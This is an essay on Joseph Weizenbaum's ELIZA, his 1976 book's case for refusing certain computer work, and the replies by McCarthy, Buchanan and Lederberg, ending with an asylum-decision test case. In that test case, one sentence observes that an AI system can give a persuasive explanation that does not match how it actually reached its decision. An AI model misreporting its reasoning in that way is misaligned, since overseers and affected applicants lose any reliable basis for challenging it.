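# Joseph Weizenbaum's moral refusal of certain AI work as a precedent for researchers

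## How the author of ELIZA became a critic of his field

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a Berlin-born computer scientist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is remembered for the program ELIZA and the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, held typed conversations by matching patterns in the user's sentences and rearranging them, and many call it the first chatbot. In the book, published in 1976, he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, and that researchers should leave some work undone even if it would succeed. This is moral refusal, which means declining to do or support work because it is wrong. His example matters to researchers who have doubts about the consequences of their own work because he came to worry about something he had built himself.

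Weizenbaum came to the United States in 1936, when his Jewish family fled Nazi Germany. He studied mathematics at Wayne State University in Detroit, where he helped to build a digital computer in the early 1950s. He described his subsequent years in industry in a recorded conversation (Lee and Weizenbaum, 1994). For the Bendix company, he wrote software that made a small computer, the G-15, usable by people who could not otherwise have programmed it. From 1956 he worked at General Electric on ERMA, a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, and designed the machine's instruction set. When that project ended, nobody gave him anything to do, so he pursued his own interests on borrowed computer time near Stanford University. The result was SLIP, a set of tools for handling lists of symbols, such as words, within the ordinary programming language Fortran. Weizenbaum thought that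 SLIP had first brought him to MIT's attention. MIT hired him in 1963 and made him a full professor in 1970.

### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA ran on a shared computer at MIT, in a project funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. Users typed at a remote typewriter and the program typed back. It combined a general procedure for transforming sentences with a script, a separate file containing the words and rules for one kind of conversation. The script that made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist became known as DOCTOR.

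Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared the program's procedure to the way a foreigner with a good ear and little English might reply to "I am very unhappy these days". The foreigner understands only "I am", but can still politely ask how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

Weizenbaum worked through the full example of a user typing "You are very helpful". The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, which had about fifty entries in the largest script at the time. It finds "you", and because the script swaps first and second person, it turns the sentence into "I are very helpful". It then tries that keyword's decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into pieces. One template fits only sentences containing "I remind you of", so it fails. Another fits any sentence containing "I are", and cuts this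 one into four pieces: an empty piece, "I", "are", and "very helpful". A reassembly rule for that template then joins a stock phrase to the fourth piece, and the typewriter prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The program also keeps count of the reassembly rules it has used, so that the next sentence of the same form gets a different stock phrase, "Does it please you to believe I am". Both phrases appear a few lines apart in Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, where they look like a therapist trying a different approach. Some keywords outrank others. "Everybody" outranks "I", on the theory that a person who complains about everybody usually has somebody in mind. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier. The second method produces the last and most impressive line of the sample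 conversation. The user types "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA prints a question connecting it with the boyfriend she had mentioned near the start.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a therapist because the role let a program with almost no knowledge of the world keep a conversation going. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose and does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users supplied the meaning of its replies in the same way.

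Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret machines, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration. The evidence is fairly good. In a short 1962 article on a program that played the board game gomoku, Weizenbaum wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool observers for some time. In the ELIZA paper, he sketched experiments in which researchers would let subjects believe they were typing to a person, gradually make the program worse, and see when the subjects stopped believing it. Shrager also describes an outline, found in the MIT archives and signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

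But Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, though a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person conversation. He also planned an improved ELIZA that would store facts about the world and build up a picture of its user, which suggests he wanted a better conversational program. Shrager's claim, in his subtitle, that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all" goes further than the 1966 paper supports. The early writings do show that Weizenbaum distrusted the appearance of intelligence before ELIZA made him famous. In 1966 he noted that people increasingly based important decisions on computer output. He also wrote that ELIZA had shown how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment worth believing, and that "a certain danger lurks there."

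### Three reactions

Weizenbaum later said that three responses to ELIZA shocked him. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews teaching page on his book, lists them: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and others believed that it had solved the problem of understanding natural language.

The usual example of a user wanting privacy with ELIZA is Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the story without alarm, as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion. By 1976 he was writing that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote does not support so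 strong a claim, since a secretary whose employer is watching her type may simply want him to stop.

Pamela McCorduck, later a historian of artificial intelligence, disliked Weizenbaum but describes a better case. She was working at Stanford in 1965 when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov asked to try a similar program there. He typed that he was tired from travelling, the program prompted him to talk about his family, and he confided his worries about his wife and children in front of the people standing around him. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, an excerpt from her memoir, McCorduck (2020) recalls this as the moment when the field became "something deeper and richer" for her, though Weizenbaum drew the opposite lesson from the same behaviour.

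Weizenbaum had tried to prevent the belief that ELIZA understood language. He opened the 1966 paper by promising to explain the program so plainly that its magic would crumble, and he closed the 1967 one by calling machine understanding a problem "not yet solved". But soon after the 1966 paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a consulting firm near MIT, wrote his own version in Lisp. That copy spread through the early computer network ARPANET, according to Shrager, and researchers elsewhere came to know ELIZA as a program that talked.

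Weizenbaum was not yet a critic of his field in 1967. He held that all understanding, human or mechanical, is understanding for some purpose, and he was willing to say that his newer programs "understood what they were being told" within a narrow topic such as the area of a ball. He argued that anyone who says machines will never understand certain ideas can mean at most that those ideas belong to purposes the speaker judges inappropriate for machines. He meant this to deflate the sceptics, but nine years later he centred his own book on a judgment about which purposes are inappropriate for machines.

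### The quarrel with Colby

The main psychiatrist who expected automated therapy was Kenneth Colby of Stanford, who had been using computers to model neurosis and had worked with Weizenbaum for a time. In the 1963 paper on SLIP, Weizenbaum thanked Colby for "continuing and generous advice and support". In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper came out, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) gave a preliminary account of a conversational program intended for patients in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. They wrote that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, while the human therapist would take part in designing and operating it and "would not be replaced". Decades later, in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, Colby still described himself as a psychiatrist interested in using programs "to conduct psychotherapy".

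In McCorduck's account, Colby argued that patients in public psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a program they could use at any hour was better, whatever its drawbacks. When Weizenbaum objected that human beings should listen to the troubles of other human beings, Colby replied that this was his point, since nobody was available to listen. To the charge that such programs were dehumanising, he answered that herding thousands of patients into hospitals was what dehumanised them, and that computers might give some of them back their individuality.

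Weizenbaum's first published response was mild. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field and that he had no intention of pursuing the therapeutic side of his work, though it might conceivably lead somewhere. He expected the unsolved technical problems to postpone Colby's goal for "a very long time". His moral objection came later, in the introduction to the 1976 book, in a passage that Knud Fjeldsted copied into the manual for a Danish microcomputer version of ELIZA. As Fjeldsted quotes him, Weizenbaum had thought it essential that a helper share in the other person's experience of a problem and come to understand it through empathy. He had not imagined that even one practising psychiatrist would want to see this "entirely supplanted by pure technique".

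Colby could answer that he had never proposed to abolish therapists, but a therapist who designs and runs a system for several hundred people an hour does not share in the experience of any of them. The two men were making different comparisons. Colby compared the program with having no therapist, while Weizenbaum compared it with what he took therapy to be. Colby has a strong case if patients benefit mainly from putting their troubles into words, but if they benefit from another person's understanding, his program had none to offer. Weizenbaum's full case against machine psychotherapy, meaning treatment in which a program replaces the human therapist, would not depend on whether patients got better.

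McCorduck gives a less flattering account of where his objection came from. By her telling, Weizenbaum was already complaining at the time of Yershov's visit that Colby had "ripped him off" and that Colby's program was just a version of ELIZA. (She calls Colby's program Doctor, which is easy to confuse with Weizenbaum's script.) Colby answered that they had collaborated only briefly, that he had contributed the program's psychiatric skill himself, and that he was attempting something practical while Weizenbaum had done nothing to improve a toy. McCorduck suggests that Weizenbaum "turned to moralizing" perhaps because his complaint about credit got nowhere.

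There are reasons to be cautious about McCorduck's account. She agreed with Colby, worked for someone sympathetic to his side of the field, and writes that her own earlier history of artificial intelligence had made Weizenbaum her "determined enemy". Her link between the grievance and the moral objection is a guess, and she presents it as one. She also wrongly calls SLIP a dialect of Lisp. The charge that Weizenbaum never improved ELIZA is wrong too, since his 1967 paper describes a rewritten program that could calculate, remember results and switch between scripts.

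Weizenbaum's version also has a weakness. He said his objection came from shock at how people had received ELIZA, but he expressed no shock in what he published in 1967, when he already knew about the secretary's request and Colby's proposal. The omission is weak evidence, since a technical journal is an unlikely place to express moral outrage, but it is consistent with McCorduck's order of events.

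The journal received Weizenbaum's paper in September 1965 and published it in January 1966, and Colby's paper appeared that February. Neither man is likely to have drawn on the other's published article, so any borrowing must have happened through their private contacts. The 1966 ELIZA paper does not cite Colby, which is curious after the thanks of 1963 and could reflect a falling-out or an oversight. Only private papers or other witnesses could show when Weizenbaum first complained about credit and whether the complaint had anything to do with his ethics. Even a proven grudge would mainly weaken his testimony about his own feelings, and it would not show that a program is fit to be a therapist.

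### Mumford and the book

Weizenbaum's contacts outside his field partly explain why his book went beyond a feud over one program to consider the place of computers in human affairs generally. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, has studied his letters to Lewis Mumford, the American historian whose *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and later books had made him one of the best-known critics of modern technology. Mumford held that large technical systems tend to turn the people in them into components. Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a "community of criticism", although writers have often treated him as a lone computer scientist denouncing computers. Loeb also argues that Weizenbaum found the critic's role lonely and hard. These two claims are compatible if most of that community worked outside computer science departments.

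Weizenbaum's broader claims belong to that older line of thought. In a passage quoted in Berry (2023), *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures already at work in a technological society. He also took the term "instrumental reason" from earlier philosophers, using it for the habit he opposed of reasoning only about efficient means and never about whether the ends are right. It is harder to say how much he took from Mumford and how much Mumford confirmed what he already thought. Weizenbaum added a technical reputation and a program of his own to use as an example.

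W. H. Freeman published Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. By 19 March, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had sent a review to the *New York Times* and shared the text with John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later commented on Weizenbaum's motives in his own review. *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976) repeats Weizenbaum's explanation that he wrote the book because he had seen people treat one of his programs as "an empathic companion".

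## Which work he said should be refused, and why

Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain, so the book's argument does not depend on machines remaining unintelligent. McCarthy still read it as an argument that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) cited the page where he had written otherwise.

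Weizenbaum claimed that a computer's intelligence must be "alien" to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs. A machine might learn from experience, but not by growing up in a human body among other people. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book, explains that although a computer can reach a decision on any subject, it therefore does so without the concerns that people have because of their bodies and their history.

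Weizenbaum was less careful elsewhere in the book. He wrote, in a sentence quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*, that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". That covers nearly everything people care about. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since a machine could be alien to grief and still schedule trains well.

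Weizenbaum thought that no fact about machines could settle which jobs to keep from computers, and that the limits on their use were "statable only in terms of oughts". He feared that instrumental reason, the habit of attending to means alone, was crowding out such moral questions. He shared this idea with the Frankfurt School, the German social philosophers around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno.

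A University of St Andrews lecture slide titled *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his examples. During the Vietnam War, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested using landmines widely instead. By offering a substitute, they accepted the military aim and argued only about the means.

Weizenbaum thought computers made the habit worse because people took them as a model for all thinking and so came to treat every problem as technical. Angus found this persuasive but incomplete. Weizenbaum did not explain why societies choose to think this way, whereas the Frankfurt School hypothesised that market exchange trains people to reduce unlike things to a common quantity. Weizenbaum also said little about what the better kind of reason would consist of. This second gap matters more to a researcher, who can do little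 with advice to judge rather than calculate unless somebody can say what good judgement looks like.

### Two kinds of work

Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), who ran the working group on computers and ethics at a later computing conference, reports that Weizenbaum offered computer scientists a minimal rule there: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The last chapter of the book also rules out computers for some tasks that people may and should do.

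Weizenbaum called one kind of project "obscene". The education writer Stephen Downes quotes him as saying that merely contemplating such a project should cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person". Weizenbaum's example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He put in the same category any project to substitute a computer for a person in a role that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". That includes machine psychotherapy, which he rejected as immoral even though he had little doubt that it was technically possible.

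Disgust is a poor guide here. Researchers have since connected computers to the brains of monkeys, and that work helped produce implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm. Someone revolted by the animal experiment may still think the implant worth having, and the revulsion does not resolve the conflict. The part of the category that concerns respect and understanding is easier to defend, because it at least gives a reason people can discuss.

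The other kind of work Weizenbaum said to avoid is that which "can easily be seen to have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side ...". He wanted nobody to undertake such a project without very careful forethought, and he thought it should stop if its supporters could not show that it met a pressing human need that people could not readily meet in some other way. This rule is softer than his objection to replacing therapists, for which he allowed no such exception.

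His main example was speech recognition. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *And finally …*, lists his reasons: the systems might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use them to control ships by voice, and listening machines might monitor telephones. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum supported the concern about telephones with an August 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because no machine could yet transcribe them.

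The inference was reasonable, but it fits his category badly because he could foresee quite clearly both mass surveillance and the "fully automated battlefield" that he believed the project's military sponsor had in mind. His real objection was that powerful organisations would misuse the technology in predictable ways. This is a better argument than an appeal to unknown side effects, but opponents can answer it with predictable benefits. Lederberg did so in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. He granted that speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but pointed out that it might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous.

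In a passage from the book quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum argued that introducing computers into some activity may be "an irreversible commitment". Once an organisation has rebuilt itself around a computer, it cannot remove the computer without wrecking itself. The computer is then indispensable, but only to an arrangement that it helped to create. This can happen even if every individual use is harmless, so a test that looks at uses one at a time would miss it.

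Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs to help chemists and doctors, thought the criterion far too broad. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that research on energy, communication, transportation and almost anything else interesting enough to apply in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. He also thought Weizenbaum's guidelines left no room for research meant to find out what computers can and cannot do.

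Weizenbaum's rule about side effects applies only when they are irreversible as well as not fully predictable, and it makes an exception for pressing need, which Buchanan does not mention. The objection about side effects is therefore not decisive, and new research on energy might well be allowed. But the exception depends largely on the words "pressing" and "readily", and Weizenbaum gave no way to measure either. Buchanan's complaint about exploratory research is harder to answer, because a researcher trying to discover what a machine can do cannot yet show that it meets any need.

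### The argument in three steps

Buchanan also did Weizenbaum the service of setting out his argument, which the book scatters over some 280 pages. With "some misgivings" about the compression, he reduced it to this:

1. It is wrong to cause anyone to treat people as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
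3. Therefore it is wrong to put computers in charge of human affairs, meaning tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

The premise about whole persons is moral, and no advance in computing could refute it. Buchanan objected that it is not easy to apply, because it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous. He gave voting as an example. Elections should treat voters as anonymous units, as they do, because anonymity protects them and makes their votes count equally.

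In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum came close to conceding this point. He admitted that surgeons could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient, and he asked that they keep some perception of the patient as a whole person. That is sensible, but it differs from the principle he defended on a later page, where he called it "simply a statement of fact" that treating someone as less than a whole person always dehumanises them. If surgeons and election officials may set most of the person aside for a good purpose, someone has to decide which purposes are good enough, because the principle alone doesn't specify them.

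The premise about understanding does depend on what machines can do. In 1976 a programmer had to write down, in a formal language, more or less everything the computer needed to know about a problem, so it was easy to see how much of human life would be left out. The language models of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about bereavement, shame and fear, and they can discuss these subjects more tactfully than many people can. It is no longer plausible that a computer can deal only with what a programmer has spelled out for it.

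A defender of Weizenbaum can answer that a model has learned descriptions of grief but has never grieved. Its knowledge is then still "alien" in his sense, because the word was always about where a machine's knowledge comes from. But if no performance, however good, could count against the claim that computers do not understand, then the claim is no longer a reason to expect them to do the job badly, and it has to support refusing the work in some other way.

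Weizenbaum seems to have wanted the refusal to be both provisional and permanent, and he argued for both on the same page of the book. In a sentence Angus quotes, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so people ought not "now" to give computers any task that demands wisdom. Better machines weaken this argument, but not the one he made about judicial and psychiatric decisions, which *The Limits of Computation* quotes. He wrote that computers might even get some of these decisions right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

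The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Judges and doctors do not fully understand the people in front of them either, so a lack of full understanding cannot be enough to disqualify a decision-maker. Buchanan noticed that the view, pushed to extremes, makes even the worst human decision-makers better qualified than the best programs will ever be. Weizenbaum needed a further premise, perhaps that a person is owed a decision by somebody who could understand them, even if he or she often fails to. Many people feel this about judges, but the three steps do not establish it.

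Buchanan's summary leaves out how Weizenbaum argued against machine psychotherapy. He compared it with the prefrontal lobotomy, which also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients who got their therapy from a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this image of what a human being is would spread through the culture and do great harm. These are predictions about people, so the relevant evidence is how patients think of themselves after months of using such a program, rather than how clever the program is. Weizenbaum offered no such evidence, and he made the claim partly untestable by adding that he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a "sufficiently encompassing" sense.

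Buchanan recommended worrying less about which tasks computers perform and more about who controls them. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. A program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and let people question its assumptions. He preferred the attitude of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician and founder of cybernetics, who had proposed leaving to people what belongs to people and to computers what belongs to computers. That sounds more constructive than refusal, but it only restates the problem, since Weizenbaum's question was what belongs to people.

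### Conscience, and reasons left unspoken

Weizenbaum did not claim authority over other researchers. In a line that Downes quotes, he wrote that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself". He urged people to find the courage to say no when an "inner voice" tells them an act is wrong, and he told McCarthy that nobody needs experts or a priesthood for moral guidance.

This modesty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because an objection that every civilised person should share is more than a private scruple. Buchanan raised the more practical difficulty that, since we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted." Colby had presumably consulted his and concluded that he should build a program for patients who had no therapist. On Buchanan's reading, Weizenbaum's attacks on colleagues depended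 on whether they had listened to their inner voices, which an outsider cannot check.

Weizenbaum's appeal to conscience is most extreme in his writing on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, biologists had publicly asked their colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments because the results might be dangerous. In the book, Weizenbaum questioned why stopping such research should need a justification. He suggested that the obligation to exempt life from "the madness of treating everything as an object" was sufficient reason, and "one that does not even have to be spoken". He attacked the research again in a letter that *Science* published on 2 July 1976. Buchanan cites the letter as expressing the same theme as the book's refusals, that no benefit justifies meddling with certain tools.

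This view has some merit. A researcher who has to defend every refusal with an estimate of risks has accepted that a low enough estimate would oblige them to carry on. People who refuse to take part in torture do not usually owe anyone such an estimate. Weizenbaum complained that the values of his time poisoned even the noblest acts of well-meaning people. He seems to have meant that the demand for an explanation was itself an example of instrumental reason.

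But Buchanan was right about public decisions. Recombinant DNA research offered large benefits for human health but also carried dangers, and he asked how citizens and legislators could make informed decisions if scientists would not give reasons for halting or continuing it. He thought it as mad to assume that one's own research decisions need no justification as to treat people as objects. Researchers can leave a project without explanation and wrong nobody, but if they write to *Science* to get others to stop, those others are entitled to ask why. Weizenbaum's practice was better than his theory here, since he spent a whole book giving reasons.

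Weizenbaum never gave Buchanan a full answer. He said in an email that September that the review was "sufficiently deep" to deserve a considered, carefully written response, but that he would not find the time to write one (Weizenbaum, 1976).

### A test case: deciding asylum claims

Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide asylum claims. The system would read each file, question the applicant, judge whether they have a well-founded fear of persecution, and issue the decision without an official. Applicants often have few documents, so the decision depends a good deal on whether their story is believable.

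Weizenbaum would refuse to build a system that decides asylum claims, even if it made fewer mistakes than officials do. An asylum officer's work calls for respect and understanding, if not love, and he said that computers ought not to make judicial decisions. His position is hard to defend to an applicant, for whom a mistake can mean going back to prison or torture, and who might well choose the more accurate judge. He would have to say that the basis of the decision matters more than her chances of getting the right one. Readers who accept this will find that his criterion decides the case, but others will think it leaves out the most important thing, which is her chance of a correct decision.

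Another of his objections does not require anyone to accept extra errors. In 1972 he had warned, in words quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that with such systems "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. A refused applicant needs someone to answer for the refusal. A design along the lines Buchanan suggested might help, with a program that shows its reasoning and an official who can overrule it. But the explanation would have to describe how the program actually reached its decision, and a system can produce a persuasive account that does not.

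Most real proposals would probably be less drastic, and the criterion about respect and understanding helps much less with them. The system might translate testimony, find reports on conditions in the applicant's country, or draft a decision for an official to sign. It might grant the strongest claims and send the rest to a person. Weizenbaum objected to substituting a computer for a human function, and it is unclear whether an official who signs sixty drafts a day still performs that function.

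The criterion about side effects is more useful here because it covers what happens to the institution. If the office lets its experienced interviewers go, it may be unable to return to human decisions even after discovering that the system is unfair. A trial with a fixed end date, during which the office keeps its staff, would be much easier to reverse. The same software could therefore fail the test in one country and pass it in another.

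People who wait years for a decision certainly have a pressing need, but the exception also requires that the government could not readily meet that need in another way. That depends on whether it could hire and train more officers, and a government that does not want to pay for them will say that it cannot. Weizenbaum would probably have called this a political choice presented as a technical problem, but his criterion does not settle whether a researcher should accept the government's unwillingness as a given or resist it.

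## McCarthy's review, the other critics and Weizenbaum's replies

John McCarthy was the book's best-known critic and also one of its targets. He founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and the publisher's note on IberLibro for his collected reviews credits him with inventing the programming language Lisp and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Colby's program had moved into McCarthy's laboratory, as McCorduck recalls, so he was defending work done there. In *Idle Worship*, a 1984 magazine review of the first British edition, Wood writes that Weizenbaum also scorned McCarthy's claim about formalising every aspect of the real world.

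McCarthy reviewed the book twice. "An Unreasonable Book" came out in June 1976 in the *SIGART Newsletter*, which circulated among artificial intelligence researchers, and Stanford reissued it in a memo with the reviews by Lederberg and Buchanan. A shorter review followed in *Physics Today* in January 1977, for readers who mostly worked in other fields. People had been arguing over the longer review on the computer networks well before it reached print, and Weizenbaum sent McCarthy his reply on 16 April 1976. In it he restated and answered McCarthy's points one by one. The account of the longer review below relies on that reply, and Weizenbaum was probably not the review's fairest reporter. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that he did not feel "compelled by anger" to answer his review, which suggests that anger had compelled him to answer McCarthy's.

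### Costs and benefits

In *Physics Today*, McCarthy expected full success in research on the mind to present people with "a bewildering collection of options", as successful genetic engineering would. He thought the public was entitled to decide what to do about them, but should wait until the questions became concrete and then weigh costs and benefits rather than call things obscene. To show how premature the debate was, he asked readers to imagine the 1976 presidential candidates arguing over whether computer programs should do psychiatry "while there are none that can".

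McCarthy concedes a good deal in that last remark. Ten years earlier, Colby and his colleagues had described a program meant for patients. McCarthy headed the laboratory that had housed it, and he now wrote that no program could do the job.

The test has advantages over disgust. An objector must name the harm, so other people can check whether it happens and change their minds if it does not. The test also gives the decision to the public, whereas Weizenbaum relied on the consciences of researchers.

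The weak point of McCarthy's position is that it waits until an application is concrete. Researchers and their sponsors choose what to build long before that, and the Defense Department was paying for speech recognition without asking any presidential candidate to debate it. Weizenbaum had argued in the book that an organisation which rebuilds itself around a computer may be unable to go back. If he was right, the public could receive an accurate account of the harms when it is too late to avoid them. McCarthy could have answered that small trials make an application concrete before anyone depends on it. That is a sensible amendment, but somebody still has to decide whether to build the system for the trial.

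The two men were closer on psychotherapy than their tone suggests. Weizenbaum asked "at what price" lobotomy had cured people, and said that machine psychotherapy would spread an image of human beings "prohibitively costly to human culture". Both points were about harm, so McCarthy could have weighed them against the benefits and asked for evidence, which Weizenbaum could have tried to supply. Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy had not got that far. He said people might disagree with his belief, but they would first have to understand it and take it into account.

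But "prohibitively" is ambiguous. It could mean that the harm would outweigh the value of the cures, which can be estimated, or that no number of cures could make up for it. Buchanan took Weizenbaum to hold the second view about the work he condemned most strongly. The book's remarks on connecting animal brains to computers fit that reading, because Weizenbaum called such work obscene without describing a harm that anyone could weigh against its benefits. On that subject, the cost-benefit test and moral refusal are incompatible.

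### A program that cures

By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection, other than a political one, to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered with the comparison to lobotomy and his fear that patients would come to see themselves as objects. In the reply he added that practitioners are harmed too, writing that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients mainly as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, "most importantly themselves". In a passage of the book that McCarthy quoted in *Physics Today*, Weizenbaum had raised a similar worry about psychiatry, that a therapist who thinks of himself as an information processor following rules may be unable to see the patient as anything more.

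The lobotomy comparison answers McCarthy's claim as Weizenbaum reported it. A treatment can remove the symptom that brought the patient to hospital and do terrible damage elsewhere, so saying "it cures people" does not settle whether it should be used. But doctors could observe the damage from lobotomy in patients who had become apathetic or childlike, whereas Weizenbaum had no damaged patients to cite.

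McCarthy also had an easy reply, that a treatment with such effects is not a cure. Weizenbaum would have agreed, since he doubted that a program could cure anyone in a broad enough sense of the word. Much of this part of the quarrel is about what "cure" means. If it covers the whole of a patient's life, including how she thinks of herself, then McCarthy's claim is hard to dispute, and Weizenbaum's objection is that no program will meet its condition. If it covers only the symptoms, Weizenbaum is right that more needs to be said.

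Lederberg made more progress by asking what one would need to find out. In a passage he added when revising his review, he asked whether people who used such programs were really confused, or whether many got something from the exchange while knowing that they were "at best talking to themselves". He also asked whether experiments could show that the programs helped, and whether the benefit would justify the expense. The answers so far were "speculative and anecdotal". He was sceptical about machine psychotherapy but did not treat his scepticism as conclusive. Perhaps a program could help as a book does, with the patient doing most of the work.

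The episode with Weizenbaum's secretary fits this better than it fits delusion, because she knew that ELIZA was a program. The comparison with a book is weaker, because a book does not answer, and Weizenbaum worried about what happens to people who get their answers from a machine. Lederberg's proposed research would also miss that harm unless somebody set out to measure it. A patient might become less depressed and still think less of herself as a person. Researchers could ask patients about this, but they would learn little from a clinical trial about an image of humanity spreading through a whole culture.

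### Science and the good guys

McCarthy's broadest objection in *Physics Today* was that scientists were under moral pressure to fit their theories to "religion", as they had been in Darwin's time, and that many had given in. He wrote that few would speak up for studying the genetics of human behaviour, while computer scientists from unrelated fields claimed to have proved that anti-ballistic missiles could not work, and physicists claimed to show that nuclear explosions had no peaceful use. He argued that scientists lose much of their value to society when they select facts to support comforting views or "the policies of the good guys".

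McCarthy was right about selecting facts, but declining a project is different. A researcher who refuses to work on speech recognition has not said anything false about speech. She may even refuse because she believes the research will succeed. His examples also must show more than a motive to count against the people concerned. If the computer scientists were wrong about missile defence, somebody should have been able to find the mistake in their proof.

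The charge is stronger against what Weizenbaum wrote about hypotheses. McCarthy read him as allowing scientists to keep an open mind about an idea while suggesting that it might be immoral to adopt it even tentatively. One such idea came from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence. In a passage quoted in a review from the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christian scientists, Simon observed that an ant is simple and that its behaviour looks complex largely because its surroundings are, and he proposed to explore the same hypothesis about human beings. To explore a hypothesis, scientists have to work for a while as though it might be true, and if they may not do that, they have little chance of discovering where Simon was wrong.

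In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum took a milder position. He denied saying that science leads to a wrong view of life. He said that science, or any other system of thought, gives an impoverished view when people take it to be the only legitimate one. On that principle, a psychologist may use Simon's hypothesis as long as she does not think it is the whole truth about people. But McCarthy noticed that although the book accepted information-processing models of people in principle, Weizenbaum had not named any work that met his conditions. The complaint is fair, because a psychologist who wanted to meet those conditions had no example to follow.

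Weizenbaum also asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his, and whether that knowledge came from science. It plainly did not, and few important decisions in anyone's life rest on laboratory results. The example shows that people know a great deal without doing science, but not that any of this knowledge is beyond the reach of science. Science can check paternity, and even in 1976 a blood test could sometimes rule a man out.

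McCarthy and Weizenbaum were asking different questions, as an exchange near the end of Weizenbaum's reply shows. McCarthy had written that philosophical and moral thinking had never produced a plausible model of how human beliefs relate to the physical world. Weizenbaum answered that only somebody who had mastered the entire literature could say so, and asked whether an authentic model of man could do without moral thinking. He concluded, "No wonder we talk past one another." McCarthy wanted to know how a physical thing such as a brain can have beliefs. Weizenbaum wanted an account of what matters about a person, and a complete answer to McCarthy's question might contribute very little to it.

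### Politics, motives and misreadings

McCarthy repeatedly traced the book's positions to the "new left", the radical movement that had grown up around students in the 1960s. Weizenbaum replied that "pinko" and "commie" had been used the same way not long before. He also made fun of McCarthy's hope of putting common sense into formal logic by asking whether McCarthy had "a logical calculus" in which he had proved that every idea of the new left was wrong. McCarthy had also grouped Weizenbaum with Mumford and two other critics of technology, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul. He was partly right, since Weizenbaum did write to Mumford, but the fact that Mumford held an idea does not make it mistaken.

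McCarthy also warned outside observers that a struggle at MIT over appointments and tenure lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called the claim "bizarre and absurd" and the tactic indecent. He had been a full professor since 1970, so his own job was hardly at stake, although he could have been fighting over other people's. As with McCorduck's story about credit for ELIZA, a bad motive would not refute his arguments. In his *Physics Today* review, McCarthy mentioned neither the new left nor MIT, and wrote only that Weizenbaum used "the 1960's technology of moralistic invective". McCarthy may have reconsidered the charges or had less space.

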